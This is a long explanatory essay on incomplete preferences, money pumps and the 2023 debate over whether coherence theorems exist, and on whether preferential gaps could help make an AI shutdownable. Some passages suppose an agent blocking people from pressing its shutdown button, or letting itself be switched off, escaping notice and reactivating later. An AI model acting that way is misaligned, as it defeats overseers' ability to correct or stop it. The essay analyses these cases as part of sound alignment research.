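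Opportunism takes more work, since it concerns optional swaps. When an agent knows its decision tree, its options can only shrink as it moves through the tree, so a plan that passed Strong Maximality at the start will still pass later, against fewer alternatives. But a plan that passes later may not have passed at the start. For example, A− is unacceptable while A is available but becomes acceptable once A is gone. The tie-breaking test excludes A− at that point. The test always leaves the agent at least one option, because the agent can continue its original plan. The agent therefore reaches only outcomes that were acceptable from the start.

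Petersen proves the corresponding result under uncertainty for an agent that looks ahead and makes a new plan at each node. This version requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The requirement fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and sets the prizes accordingly.

An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this requirement, but it does need a way to handle later choices between tied or incomparable options. In Petersen's procedure, the agent splits the problem into several versions, one for each way the later choice could go, solves each version, and picks the solution it likes best. This procedure can still lead to a dominated outcome if the agent uses ordinary Strong Maximality, but Petersen proves that it can't if the agent uses his dynamic rule.

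Petersen's result refutes the claim that gaps alone force an agent into dominated strategies. It does not show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule, and the guarantee does not cover possibilities the agent has never considered. For example, an agent may keep A and then discover that giving it up would have led to A+, although Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake. He also considers whether repeated use of the rule would close the gaps, a process he calls trammelling. He lists a later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In its abstract on PhilPeople, he claims to characterize the most permissive rule of this type for incomplete but transitive preferences, whereas the 2023 essay shows only that one such rule is sufficient.

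### Whether past options should count

The main objection to these rules is that they make choice depend on the past. Two clowns with the same preferences might both be offered an accounting job at a dollar below full pay. One gave up that job at full pay to join the circus, while the other never had the chance to be an accountant. The rule forbids the former accountant to accept but allows her colleague to. Refusing won't bring back her old salary, and she doesn't prefer clowning to the job on offer, so it is hard to see what reason she has to refuse that her colleague lacks.

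Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* bases expected utility theory on the opposing view. Like Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, Hammond's condition requires an agent to treat the rest of a decision tree as if it were the whole problem. An agent with the accountant's preferences may choose either B or A− when those are its only options, so Hammond's condition lets it choose either after giving up A, and it cannot be sure of avoiding A−. In later work, Hammond proves that a rule for behavior can count as avoiding regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances only if the underlying preferences are complete and transitive, among other conditions. This is consistent with Petersen's result if the agent must ignore how it reached each node, as in the 1988 paper.

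Hammond's approach lets the past matter only as part of the description of an outcome. The former accountant might regard "accounting at a dollar less, after giving up full pay" as a different and worse outcome than the same job without that history. If she prefers being a clown to that outcome, she can refuse the offer without breaking Hammond's condition. But unlike Petersen's rule, this requires her to replace her preferential gap with a preference and to care about the history for its own sake.

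Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is at the other extreme. A resolute agent picks its favorite plan at the outset and carries it out, even if this later means choosing against its preferences. Petersen notes that people in AI alignment often discuss an informal version of this idea as "updatelessness". Resolute choice makes invulnerability easy to guarantee, but it is much more demanding than Petersen's rule, which never makes the former accountant choose against a preference.

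This weakens the objection considerably. Gustafsson could still call her refusal arbitrary, but refusing leaves her no worse off by her own standards. If she can rely on herself to refuse, she can give up A for B without risking ending up with A−. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also suggests why an agent might care about the whole course of its choices. If it has large-scale, ongoing concerns, a series of separate decisions can serve them badly. The entry concedes that an agent without such concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistency over time.

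Dependence on the past also raises a practical difficulty for an AI system, which has to remember which options it gave up, or at least which plan it was following. If its operators restart it between the two swaps and it loses that record, it may accept A−. It wouldn't need a record if it settled every gap with the same utility function, say u₁. But then it would choose exactly as an expected utility maximizer does, and its gaps would not affect its behavior.

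## The 2023 dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

Thornley introduced his policy of refusing anything worse than an option already turned down as part of a wider attack on the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 February 2023, he claimed that people in AI safety had spent about fifteen years citing theorems that do not exist. He wrote that anyone could find the error by looking up what the cited theorems state. Long comment threads followed there and on LessWrong, a forum that published much of the early writing on AI alignment. Commenters argued about what "coherence theorem" means and whether an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losing out, often both at once.

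### Thornley's definition and his evidence

Thornley uses the term "coherence theorem" only for theorems which state that an agent is "liable to pursue strategies that are dominated by some other available strategy" unless its choices fit expected utility maximization. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. "Liable" makes the claim weak: Thornley explained in a comment that a coherence theorem would only have to show that each such agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He was not relying on the objection that such situations may never arise.

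As evidence that people believed in theorems like this, he added an appendix of quotations from fourteen papers, posts and web pages. Omohundro claimed in 2007 that an agent can be free of vulnerabilities only if its preferences fit a utility function. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky described the coherence theorems as a very large family, less than 5 percent of which he knew. He reasoned that when behavior fits no expected utilities, it should be possible to show that it "corresponds to a dominated strategy somehow". According to a commentary on that essay, the theorems imply that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner". In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gave much the same account, but added that the situations in which the agent loses out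 may not arise.

These passages support Thornley because they go straight from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility without mentioning Completeness. Other entries in the appendix are looser. Arbital's page on coherence theorems, for example, defines them as theorems showing that beliefs or behavior must be consistent in some way or incur some penalty, without specifying the kind of consistency or the penalty. Thornley's definition fits this description, but his critics could fairly reply that other definitions do too.

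### What the cited theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first on Thornley's list, connects the four axioms with the existence of a utility function. It implies nothing about whether an agent that violates the axioms will ever lose anything.

Leonard Savage's theorem constructs the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. For example, if you would rather have a ticket that pays $10 if it rains than one that pays $10 if it stays dry, you presumably think rain is more likely. From a longer list of axioms, Savage derives both a probability function and a utility function. The axioms include Completeness, and again the theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies.

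The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem concerns preferences between propositions, which may include propositions about the agent's own actions. It too derives an expected utility representation from axioms about those preferences, so Thornley's objection to it is the same.

Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain and also 60 percent confident that it won't. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. In general, a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. A companion result covers agents that revise their beliefs on new evidence by a rule other than conditionalization, the standard one. But both results constrain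 only beliefs, so the accountant can satisfy both when assigning probabilities to every outcome of either career and still prefer neither career.

Cox's theorem is further from what the coherence argument requires. It shows that degrees of belief have the same structure as probabilities if they satisfy certain conditions, but it doesn't involve preferences or losses.

The complete class theorem, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, is the most serious candidate. It concerns policies for choosing actions in light of observations. A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. Take a farmer who must choose a crop before knowing what the year will be like, with these invented utilities:

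| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 2 |
| Wheat | 5 | 8 |
| Barley | 4 | 7 |

Wheat dominates barley because it does better in both kinds of year. Rice has the highest expected utility if the probability of a wet year is above 6/11, and wheat does if it is lower. No probability makes barley the best choice. So a farmer who merely avoids dominated crops will act like someone who assigns probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

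The theorem falls short of what the coherence argument requires because it begins from a table with a single number in every cell. As Thornley points out, that presupposes complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each circumstance. If the farmer has a gap between a good rice harvest and a good wheat harvest, because one pays more and the other is easier work, no single numbers fit her preferences and the theorem does not apply to her. In its standard form, the theorem also rates a policy by its average payoff over the observations the agent might make in a given circumstance. It therefore assumes expected utility wherever the probabilities are known, and derives only the agent's attitude to the remaining uncertainty.

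The remaining arguments are money pumps. Omohundro's 2007 paper claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley finds two errors. Omohundro ignored Completeness, and so assumed that preferences without cycles put all the options in order. The accountant has no cyclic preferences, but she does not rank the clown's job above, below or equal to her own. Omohundro also ignored Continuity. For choices between gambles, he simplified a 1987 argument by Green, who had assumed every axiom except Independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

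Gustafsson's book is far more careful, but it appeared in 2022, after most of the posts that Thornley criticizes. Its conclusions also depend on premises such as Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson was trying to show what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is supposed to predict what advanced AI will be like.

### The argument over the name

Many commenters thought the title was false. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organization behind LessWrong, compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem, for example, proves that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a certain short list of conditions. Habryka wrote that if someone questioned those conditions and then accused everyone who had ever mentioned impossibility theorems of an error, people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed. Another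 commenter thought such a critic might have a point if people were predicting that all important elections would turn out badly because of Arrow's theorem. It would then be reasonable to ask whether the theorem's conditions hold and whether a system like approval voting gets around them.

Thornley was pressed in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* to say whose definition he was using. His more important answer was that the word "coherence" did not matter. Even without it, he argued, it would be false that theorems link every failure to maximize expected utility to dominated strategies. He also maintained that his usage was standard, at least online, and repeated eight of the quotations.

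Some critics proposed their own definitions of a coherence theorem. One counted any proof that an agent following certain principles has a certain property. Thornley accepted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then qualify, but said the coherence argument would still fail. Another critic preferred Yudkowsky's formula, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that is not shooting itself in the foot in sense X has coherence property Y. Thornley replied that, depending on the choice of X and Y, either no such theorem exists or the theorem is too weak for what people want to use it for.

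The most productive exchange was with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose essay on coherence arguments is among those in the appendix. Thornley had distinguished theorems, which can be proved without substantive assumptions, from money-pump arguments, which need them. Shah objected that theorems have assumptions too, since they typically take the form "suppose X, then Y". Thornley replied that X is then only a condition. "If James is a bachelor, James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor, so one can assert it without assuming anything about James.

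The distinction is sound, but it supports Thornley's case less than he suggests. Anyone can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by putting its premises in an "if" clause. Gustafsson's argument for Completeness would become a proof that if separability and the other premises hold, incomplete preferences are irrational. The disagreement would then be, as it should be, about whether those conditions hold for advanced AI.

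Shah supplied a small theorem to show that coherence theorems exist. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible move from one state of the world to another, and would pay $2 to go from state A to state B and $1 to go from B to C. If it would then return to A for nothing, an exploiter could repeat the cycle and collect $3 each time. To avoid this, the agent must demand at least $3 to return from C to A. In general, an agent that would pay for each of two successive moves must require payment to undo them if it is to avoid such exploitation.

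Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but denied that it was a coherence theorem in his sense, because it rules out only cycles. Shah himself noted that it implicitly assumes Completeness. The agent has a price for every move, even if that price is zero, so it can't have preferential gaps. Thornley added that avoiding cycles of strict preference is weaker than the transitivity that the complete class theorem needs, and that Gustafsson's argument for that transitivity relies on Completeness.

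By the end, Shah and Thornley disagreed about very little. Shah accepted that no theorem met Thornley's definition, though he found the definition "pretty weird". He thought it unreasonable to fault an English summary of a theorem for omitting one of its conditions, and said he would have had more sympathy with a request that researchers highlight Completeness. He also pointed out that he had made the underlying criticism in his earlier essay, without naming the axiom. He thought they still disagreed about whether people had been making a major error, but he was less interested in that question.

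### Whether avoiding losses requires complete preferences

Yudkowsky accused Thornley of confusing representation theorems with coherence theorems. He also responded to Thornley's objection that the complete class theorem assumes Completeness and Transitivity by offering arguments for both. For Transitivity, he used the familiar money pump, in which the agent pays a penny for each trade around a cycle. For Completeness, he proposed taking any two goods the agent could not compare and swapping them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He expected the agent not to object, since it had no preference either way. He claimed that these arguments and the complete class theorem together gave at least one coherence theorem, which refuted Thornley's post.

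The repair works only if the agent agrees to every swap about which it has no preference. With that habit, the accountant would end up in her old job at a dollar less. Yudkowsky's pump therefore shows an advantage of completeness, since an agent with complete and transitive preferences can safely accept any swap it doesn't mind without keeping track of what it gave up.

But the habit is an extra condition that having no preference doesn't imply. One commenter replied that a person who has no preference between two things and would rather not be pumped has no reason to make exactly the trades that complete the pump. Thornley's post already contained a policy for refusing those trades. Petersen's proof, from the same year, generalizes the point. If an agent with gaps can avoid every dominated strategy in the decision problems he covers, then a coherence theorem of the kind Thornley defined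 would be false for those problems, not just missing from the literature.

Gustafsson objected in the thread that Thornley's policy was not new, because it was a form of resolute choice, which Gustafsson had criticized in his book. He also argued that the wish to avoid money pumps could not justify the policy by itself, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences. Thornley replied that Gustafsson had reversed the argument, whose proponents infer complete preferences from the fact that an agent avoids dominated strategies. That inference is weak, he said, if the agent has another way to avoid them, regardless of which way is more reasonable.

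He also argued that a prediction about AI needs a different premise from a claim about rationality. Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability concerns which options are rational at a given point. The coherence argument needs advanced agents to be disposed to ignore options they can no longer reach when they choose, and a single advanced agent that follows Thornley's policy would be a counterexample. Gustafsson saw no reason to think artificial agents less likely than others to ignore the past, and said that an agent that has given up its old job has no reason to turn down the lower-paid version. Thornley was willing to grant the point about reasons, because he was arguing only about what such agents would do. This is a good answer to the claim that they must have complete preferences, but it doesn't estimate how many would follow the policy.

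Another commenter tried to avoid the question of what preferences the agent has by suggesting that its internal representation be separated from its outward behavior. An agent that sticks to its past choices may have gaps in its internal preferences, but to an observer it will look as if it assigned equal value to the options it first chose between. If it runs long enough to have met everything people might offer it, its behavior will look complete. A different commenter asked whether the agent would satisfy Completeness whenever it faced a decision for the second time.

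The suggestion about second decisions misdescribes the simple policy. An accountant who once gave up her job for the clown's may choose either if she faces the same pair again, since neither is worse than anything she has turned down. If one of the salaries then rises by a dollar, she may still choose either job, whereas an indifferent agent would choose the one with the extra dollar. The idea that a long history narrows an agent's choices is harder to dismiss, because each time the agent turns down an option, the policy rules out everything worse than that option.

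Habryka's remaining objections were about relevance. He wrote that it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies all the axioms except in one tiny matter that will never come up. No utility function would represent its preferences, but this would hardly affect the case for concern. He also doubted that the people Thornley quoted believed that every advanced AI would be a perfect expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky, for example, had written that it should be possible, though very difficult, to design a superintelligence that stably believes logical falsehoods. Thornley's clarification that he was attacking the weaker claim, about the existence of some harmful situation, answers the charge that he was arguing against a view nobody held, but it does not show that the gaps in an advanced agent's preferences would be large or useful.

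Habryka asked for an example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences in a situation that "doesn't seem very dumb". Others directed him to John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?*, which uses a market as the example. Habryka liked it and thought it would have made Thornley's post stronger, but he suspected that a model that included trades over time would look more like expected utility maximization.

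Several people thought he had the burden of proof backward. One commenter called Completeness "actually crazy", because every real agent has limited computing power and must use some of it for each comparison. Another suggested that closing some gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, while closing them arbitrarily could produce cycles. For example, suppose the accountant settles one gap by ranking the clown's job above her own, and another by ranking her own job with a dollar less pay above the clown's. She now prefers the clown's job to hers, hers to the lower-paid version, and the lower-paid version to the clown's. A policy could have protected her earlier preferences from exploitation, but her new ones are open to a forcing money pump.

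For the shutdown problem, whether an AI is perfectly coherent matters less than whether designers can rely on a particular gap in its coherence. One commenter described the usual prediction as being that AI systems will be coherent enough in practice that "we can't rely on incoherence in order to shut them down". A later critic objected that Thornley had attacked a weak version of the case for expected utility, and that whole "coherence theories" mattered more than individual theorems. Thornley replied that, weak or not, this version had long been prominent on LessWrong and had practical consequences. He argued that researchers at MIRI had failed to find a formula for a shutdownable agent because their belief in the coherence arguments led them to consider only agents with complete preferences. The critic still thought such arguments, broadly understood, were a reason to be skeptical of agents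 with incomplete preferences, but agreed that the matter should be settled by examining Thornley's proposal directly.

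## Whether agents would come to complete their preferences

An agent that cannot be money-pumped may still gain by completing its preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell made the best-known case for this in 2023, developing it from a model that Wentworth had first proposed in defense of incomplete preferences. If they are right, a design that relies on incomplete preferences to keep an AI system safe will fail once the system becomes capable enough to complete them.

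### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth modelled an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. When members disagree, it keeps its current option, so its final option depends on its starting one. The committee needs one member for each ranking in the smallest set such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when every ranking in the set puts X above Y.

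Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Each trader can refuse any deal that affects their own holdings. The market's behavior therefore depends on who owns what, and no single utility function over its total holdings describes it. Even so, no one can exploit the market with a money pump.

A reader suggested in the comments on *Why Subagents?* that the unanimity rule accounted for the whole result, and Wentworth agreed that it accounted for most of it. A preferential gap doesn't by itself determine what an agent will do. Wentworth's committee refuses to trade across a gap, as an agent with Bewley's inertia would, while Thornley's agents may choose either option.

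### The contract

Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that the members of such a committee would make binding agreements. Wentworth returned to the idea when Thornley entered the AI Alignment Awards contest with a proposal to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. David gets 1 unit of utility from mushroom, 2 from pepperoni and 3 from anchovy. John gets 2 from mushroom, 3 from pepperoni and 1 from anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each.

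John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. Together they block a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would please them both. So before any trades are offered, each could agree to give up his veto if the other does.

Whether this deal is good for both depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that they have a 20 percent chance of holding mushroom and being offered anchovy, and an 80 percent chance of holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose, because he would usually end up with pepperoni instead of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter.

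| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Randomized contract | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The randomized contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and turns all the mushroom into pepperoni, so each of them gains 0.2.

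The contract also makes the committee act like a single expected utility maximizer. If each pizza's score is twice David's utility plus John's, mushroom scores 4, while anchovy and pepperoni both score 7. A maximizer of this score would always swap mushroom for anchovy and wouldn't mind whether it swapped anchovy for pepperoni, so it could toss a coin. The committee behaves this way too. More generally, if the members can randomize, an agreement maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities whenever no other agreement would be better for all of them.

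Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a preferential gap between C and each of them. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that only preferences a utility function can represent would survive. They therefore dismiss the idea of using such unstable preferences for alignment.

Wentworth and Lorell offered the argument as a sketch and listed several weaknesses. If the members expect different offers, there may be no contract that appeals to both. The argument also oddly assumes that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight by adjusting an agent's preferences before it starts trading.

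### Thornley's replies

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that an agent following his Caprice rule needs no contract. If it holds mushroom and foresees a later chance to trade anchovy for pepperoni, it won't settle for mushroom, so it already makes the improvement the contract was supposed to secure.

An agent that can't foresee the later trade will sometimes miss out, but Thornley argued that this gives it no reason to change its preferences, since it doesn't know what it missed. A farsighted designer might still complete a shortsighted agent's preferences, but a designer who wants the agent to have preferential gaps can leave them incomplete.

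He added that completing the preferences might not help even then. Suppose a shortsighted agent must choose between A and B. Either B will lead to an offer of A+ or A will lead to an offer of B+, with a 50 percent chance of each. The agent has a 50 percent chance of missing an improvement whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. David and John are in this position when they sign. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each choice as a choice between lotteries. In his example, an accountant's career scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a musician's scores 10 and 0, and a better-paid accountant's scores 0 and 11. The agent gives love a weight of anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and gives the rest to money. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of the musician's career and a 10 percent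 chance of the better-paid accountant's has expected scores of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love has a weight of 0.6, the gamble is worth 5.84 and the ordinary accountant's career is worth 4. If love has a weight of 0.4, the gamble is worth 4.26 and the ordinary accountant's career is worth 6. Because the ranking changes with the weights, the agent has a gap between the two options, and its own standards allow it to pick either.

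### The argument without a committee

Thornley's answer covers one choice at a time, but the contract argument is stronger when it covers several possible choices together, and it then doesn't need a committee. Suppose the woman torn between accounting and clowning will have to choose tomorrow. She thinks the accounting job is equally likely to come with the usual pay or with an extra dollar. Either way, she has no preference between accounting and clowning, so she plans to toss a coin. That gives her a 25 percent chance of accounting at the usual pay, a 25 percent chance of accounting with the extra dollar and a 50 percent chance of clowning.

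She could instead decide today to be a clown if the pay is as usual and an accountant if the extra dollar is on offer. Her chance of clowning would still be 50 percent, but she would get the extra dollar whenever she became an accountant. The Independence axiom implies that she prefers this policy to tossing coins. With a range of possible salaries, she could improve any policy in the same way unless it had a cutoff, with accounting above it and clowning below. Someone who follows a cutoff acts as if she had complete preferences.

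This is the contract argument applied to a single person who can plan. She doesn't have to bargain with anyone, and she doesn't have to change her preferences if she can rely on herself to carry out the policy. The argument is also awkward for Thornley in particular, because he defines a lack of preference as a disposition to choose sometimes one option and sometimes the other. An agent that chooses this way at both salaries does worse on average, by its own standards, than one that follows the cutoff.

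Petersen challenged Wentworth to produce a commitment that an agent with gaps in its preferences, rather than a set of negotiating subagents, would strictly prefer to what it would otherwise have done. The cutoff policy is such a commitment if the agent knows that it would otherwise toss coins. This does not contradict Petersen's invulnerability result, because always choosing accounting and always choosing clowning are both acceptable plans, and tossing a coin becomes worse than the cutoff only when the agent considers it in advance, as a mixture.

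She could resist the argument by comparing the two policies case by case. If the pay is as usual, the cutoff makes her a clown when the coin might have made her an accountant, and she doesn't mind which. If the extra dollar is on offer, the cutoff makes her an accountant when the coin might have made her a clown, and again she doesn't mind. The coin therefore never gives her a job she likes less than the one the cutoff would have given her. The principle of Statewise Maximality permits her to have no preference between policies in such cases. A rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires her to prefer the policy that gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson defend this second principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Thornley would find it hard to reject, since he suggested elsewhere in the comments on *Why Not Subagents* that advanced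 agents would plausibly respect dominance principles of this kind.

The argument still needs an agent that considers its possible choices together and thinks both offers are possible. An agent certain that nobody would offer the extra dollar would gain nothing from the cutoff. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's small examples worked only because they left out most of the trades a real agent might face, and he has a point here. The more offers an agent takes into account, the more of its gaps a single policy can exploit. But the strength of the pressure depends on the stakes, and in this example the reward for planning is a one in four chance of an extra dollar.

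### Trammelling

An agent might also come to act as if its preferences were complete without deciding to. Each time it turns down an option, Petersen's rule requires it to take more past options into account, and after enough choices it might have no freedom left. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling and says it occurs when earlier choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose.

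Whether it occurs depends on what the agent foresees.

| What the agent foresees | Trammelling |
|---|---|
| Every possible course of events, though perhaps not which one will happen | None |
| Only some of them, but no new outcomes turn up | None |
| Only some of them, and new outcomes turn up | Sometimes, within limits |

Petersen and Eric Chen defend the top row with a conceptual argument rather than a proof. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it is only carrying out a plan it picked freely. Petersen proves the result in the middle row for cases without chance events. In those cases, the agent can still reach any outcome that was acceptable at the start.

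The former accountant illustrates the bottom row. Petersen's rule makes her refuse her old job at a dollar less, and this counts as trammelling if she did not expect the offer. If she had known about the offer from the start, her later refusal would not count, because no acceptable plan would have ended with the lower-paid job.

Petersen limits how far this can go by sorting outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes within a class, but not outcomes from different classes. However many choices it makes, it stays free to choose among the best outcomes of the different classes. But not all preferences can be sorted this way. For example, a clown's career at ten million a year can be compared with both accounting and ordinary clowning, even though those two can't be compared with each other. The guarantee therefore suits gaps that no improvement can close, such as those Thornley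 wants between trajectories of different lengths, but doesn't cover everyday gaps, which a large enough improvement can close.

Wentworth thought Petersen had defined the problem away. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he wrote that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. For the shutdown problem, he cared about what the agent does, not what it was once permitted to do. An agent that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the button might later stop people from pressing it.

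Petersen agreed that gaps alone do not make an agent shutdownable and said that Thornley's other conditions were there to prevent this. But he denied that the agent's preferences had become complete. He argued that an agent that picks B over A+ today may pick A+ tomorrow, and that it is not indifferent between them, since it might still take A+ if B+ were also on offer. He is right about choices that the agent did not plan for, but the cutoff argument favors Wentworth when the agent did plan for them.

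Another commenter argued that an agent may cross a gap as a means to an end. Suppose an agent has a gap between every outcome in which someone has pressed its button and every outcome in which nobody has. It sees that it could let itself be switched off, escape notice for a while, and then reactivate under better conditions. Refusing because the first step crosses a gap would mean passing up a sure gain, but accepting would mean that the gap hadn't stopped the agent from steering what happens to the button. Petersen replied that his rule doesn't require the agent to favor one side of a gap over the other. That is true of final outcomes, but it doesn't rule out crossing a gap on the way to a better outcome. Designers therefore have to specify which outcomes the gaps separate, and a gap between two states that the agent may pass through offers little protection.

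### Whether an agent would defend its gaps

An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences. If it prefers X to Y and someone reverses that preference, it will later choose Y, which is worse by its present standards. In his contest entry, which he quoted under *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley conceded that this reason does not extend to gaps. If an agent with a gap between X and Y came to prefer X, it would choose X, which is not worse than Y by its present standards. He called this "a serious limitation" and did not yet know whether he could overcome it.

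Thornley planned to explore two remedies. The first draws on the philosopher Tim L. Williamson, who argues that agents will often want to keep the gaps in their preferences, because closing them leads to choices elsewhere that look bad by the agent's present standards. Thornley had read only a short version, which did not convince him. The second was to train agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he did not want to rely on that.

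An agent that gains nothing by closing a gap in its preferences will not make even a small sacrifice to close it, so such gaps are somewhat stable. But the agent has equally little reason to sacrifice anything to keep a gap, so it would not resist further training that closed it.

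## The argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and so maximize expected utility

An agent that would not defend its preferential gaps might still keep them if nothing else closed them. Proponents of the coherence argument expect developers and competitors to close them, because departures from the axioms supposedly leave an agent open to exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, examines this prediction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to those of humans. He breaks the argument into three premises:

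- AGI will not be exploitable, meaning that no series of trades will lead it to a guaranteed loss.
- An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms is exploitable.
- Knowing that AGI will act as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

If AGI will not be exploitable and every violation of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, then AGI will satisfy the axioms and so act as an expected utility maximizer. The argument includes a premise about prediction because this conclusion would otherwise be of little use. Bales rejects all three premises, but he thinks the reasons they fail suggest a better argument.

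### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

Bales bases the case for unexploitable AGI on the effort that will go into making it capable. Developers will work on their systems directly, keep the most capable ones, and use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should make AGI less exploitable. Omohundro expected AI systems to repair their own preferences, but Bales is unsure they would and does not rely on this.

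Some successful organizations are exploitable. Suppose the three directors of a company vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences like the professor's. Many boards in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other benefits. A board has to combine the views of several people and a developer training a single system does not, but the example still suggests that competition doesn't always eliminate exploitable preferences.

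Greater intelligence might even make an agent more exploitable. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent and more trouble noticing when they conflict. Bales considers these points suggestive but not decisive, and bases his argument on weighing benefits against drawbacks.

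An AGI can lose to an exploiter only if someone knows about its weakness, wants to use it and has the means. If the AGI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. How often such people turn up therefore matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to fix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system loses $60 whenever it deals with an exploiter, and that one dealing in 10,000 is with an exploiter. The developer then gains by making the system immune only if that costs less than 0.6 cents per dealing.

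An agent that is immune to money pumps is still vulnerable to most of what people ordinarily call exploitation. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work on agents that satisfy every axiom, so an adversary could try them on an AGI with fully coherent preferences.

But developers who work to make an AGI's preferences more consistent could spend that effort on other improvements. A better understanding of financial markets, for example, might save the AGI more money than greater consistency would.

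Consistency also takes computing power. An agent that describes the world by fifty yes-or-no facts has more than a quadrillion possible states to consider. Some researchers conclude that no realistic agent could even act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales thinks this goes too far, because an agent can use a coarser description (ten facts give only 1,024 states) or settle for an approximation, though both have drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that for a large class of utility functions, an agent with realistic computing power can't make choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximize the function. It can approximately maximize the function or satisfy the axioms, but not both. Levine, who presents competition as one reason to expect utility maximizers, also calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

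The last drawback Bales describes arises when an AGI trains its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to get A rather than C, even though the original AGI prefers C. The AGI therefore has some reason not to make its successor more consistent than itself. This argument is stronger for cycles than for gaps. If the AGI has a gap between X and Y and its successor prefers X, the successor might pay a penny to get X instead of Y. The AGI would not object if it also had a gap between Y and X minus a penny.

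Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't estimate either, and the balance could shift. At the invented rate above, a system that made a hundred million deals would lose $600,000, and a weakness that became widely known would attract more exploiters. Bales mentions that adversaries who obtained an AGI's source code might exploit it more easily. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv's work on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory.

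He does accept the weaker claim that the effort put into AGI will probably push it toward unexploitable behavior, especially in situations it often encounters and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AGI might look like an expected utility maximizer in most of its dealings with people but not elsewhere. Anyone who wants an AI system to keep a particular preferential gap would therefore need to know how often the gap would put the system at a disadvantage.

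### The axiom without a money pump

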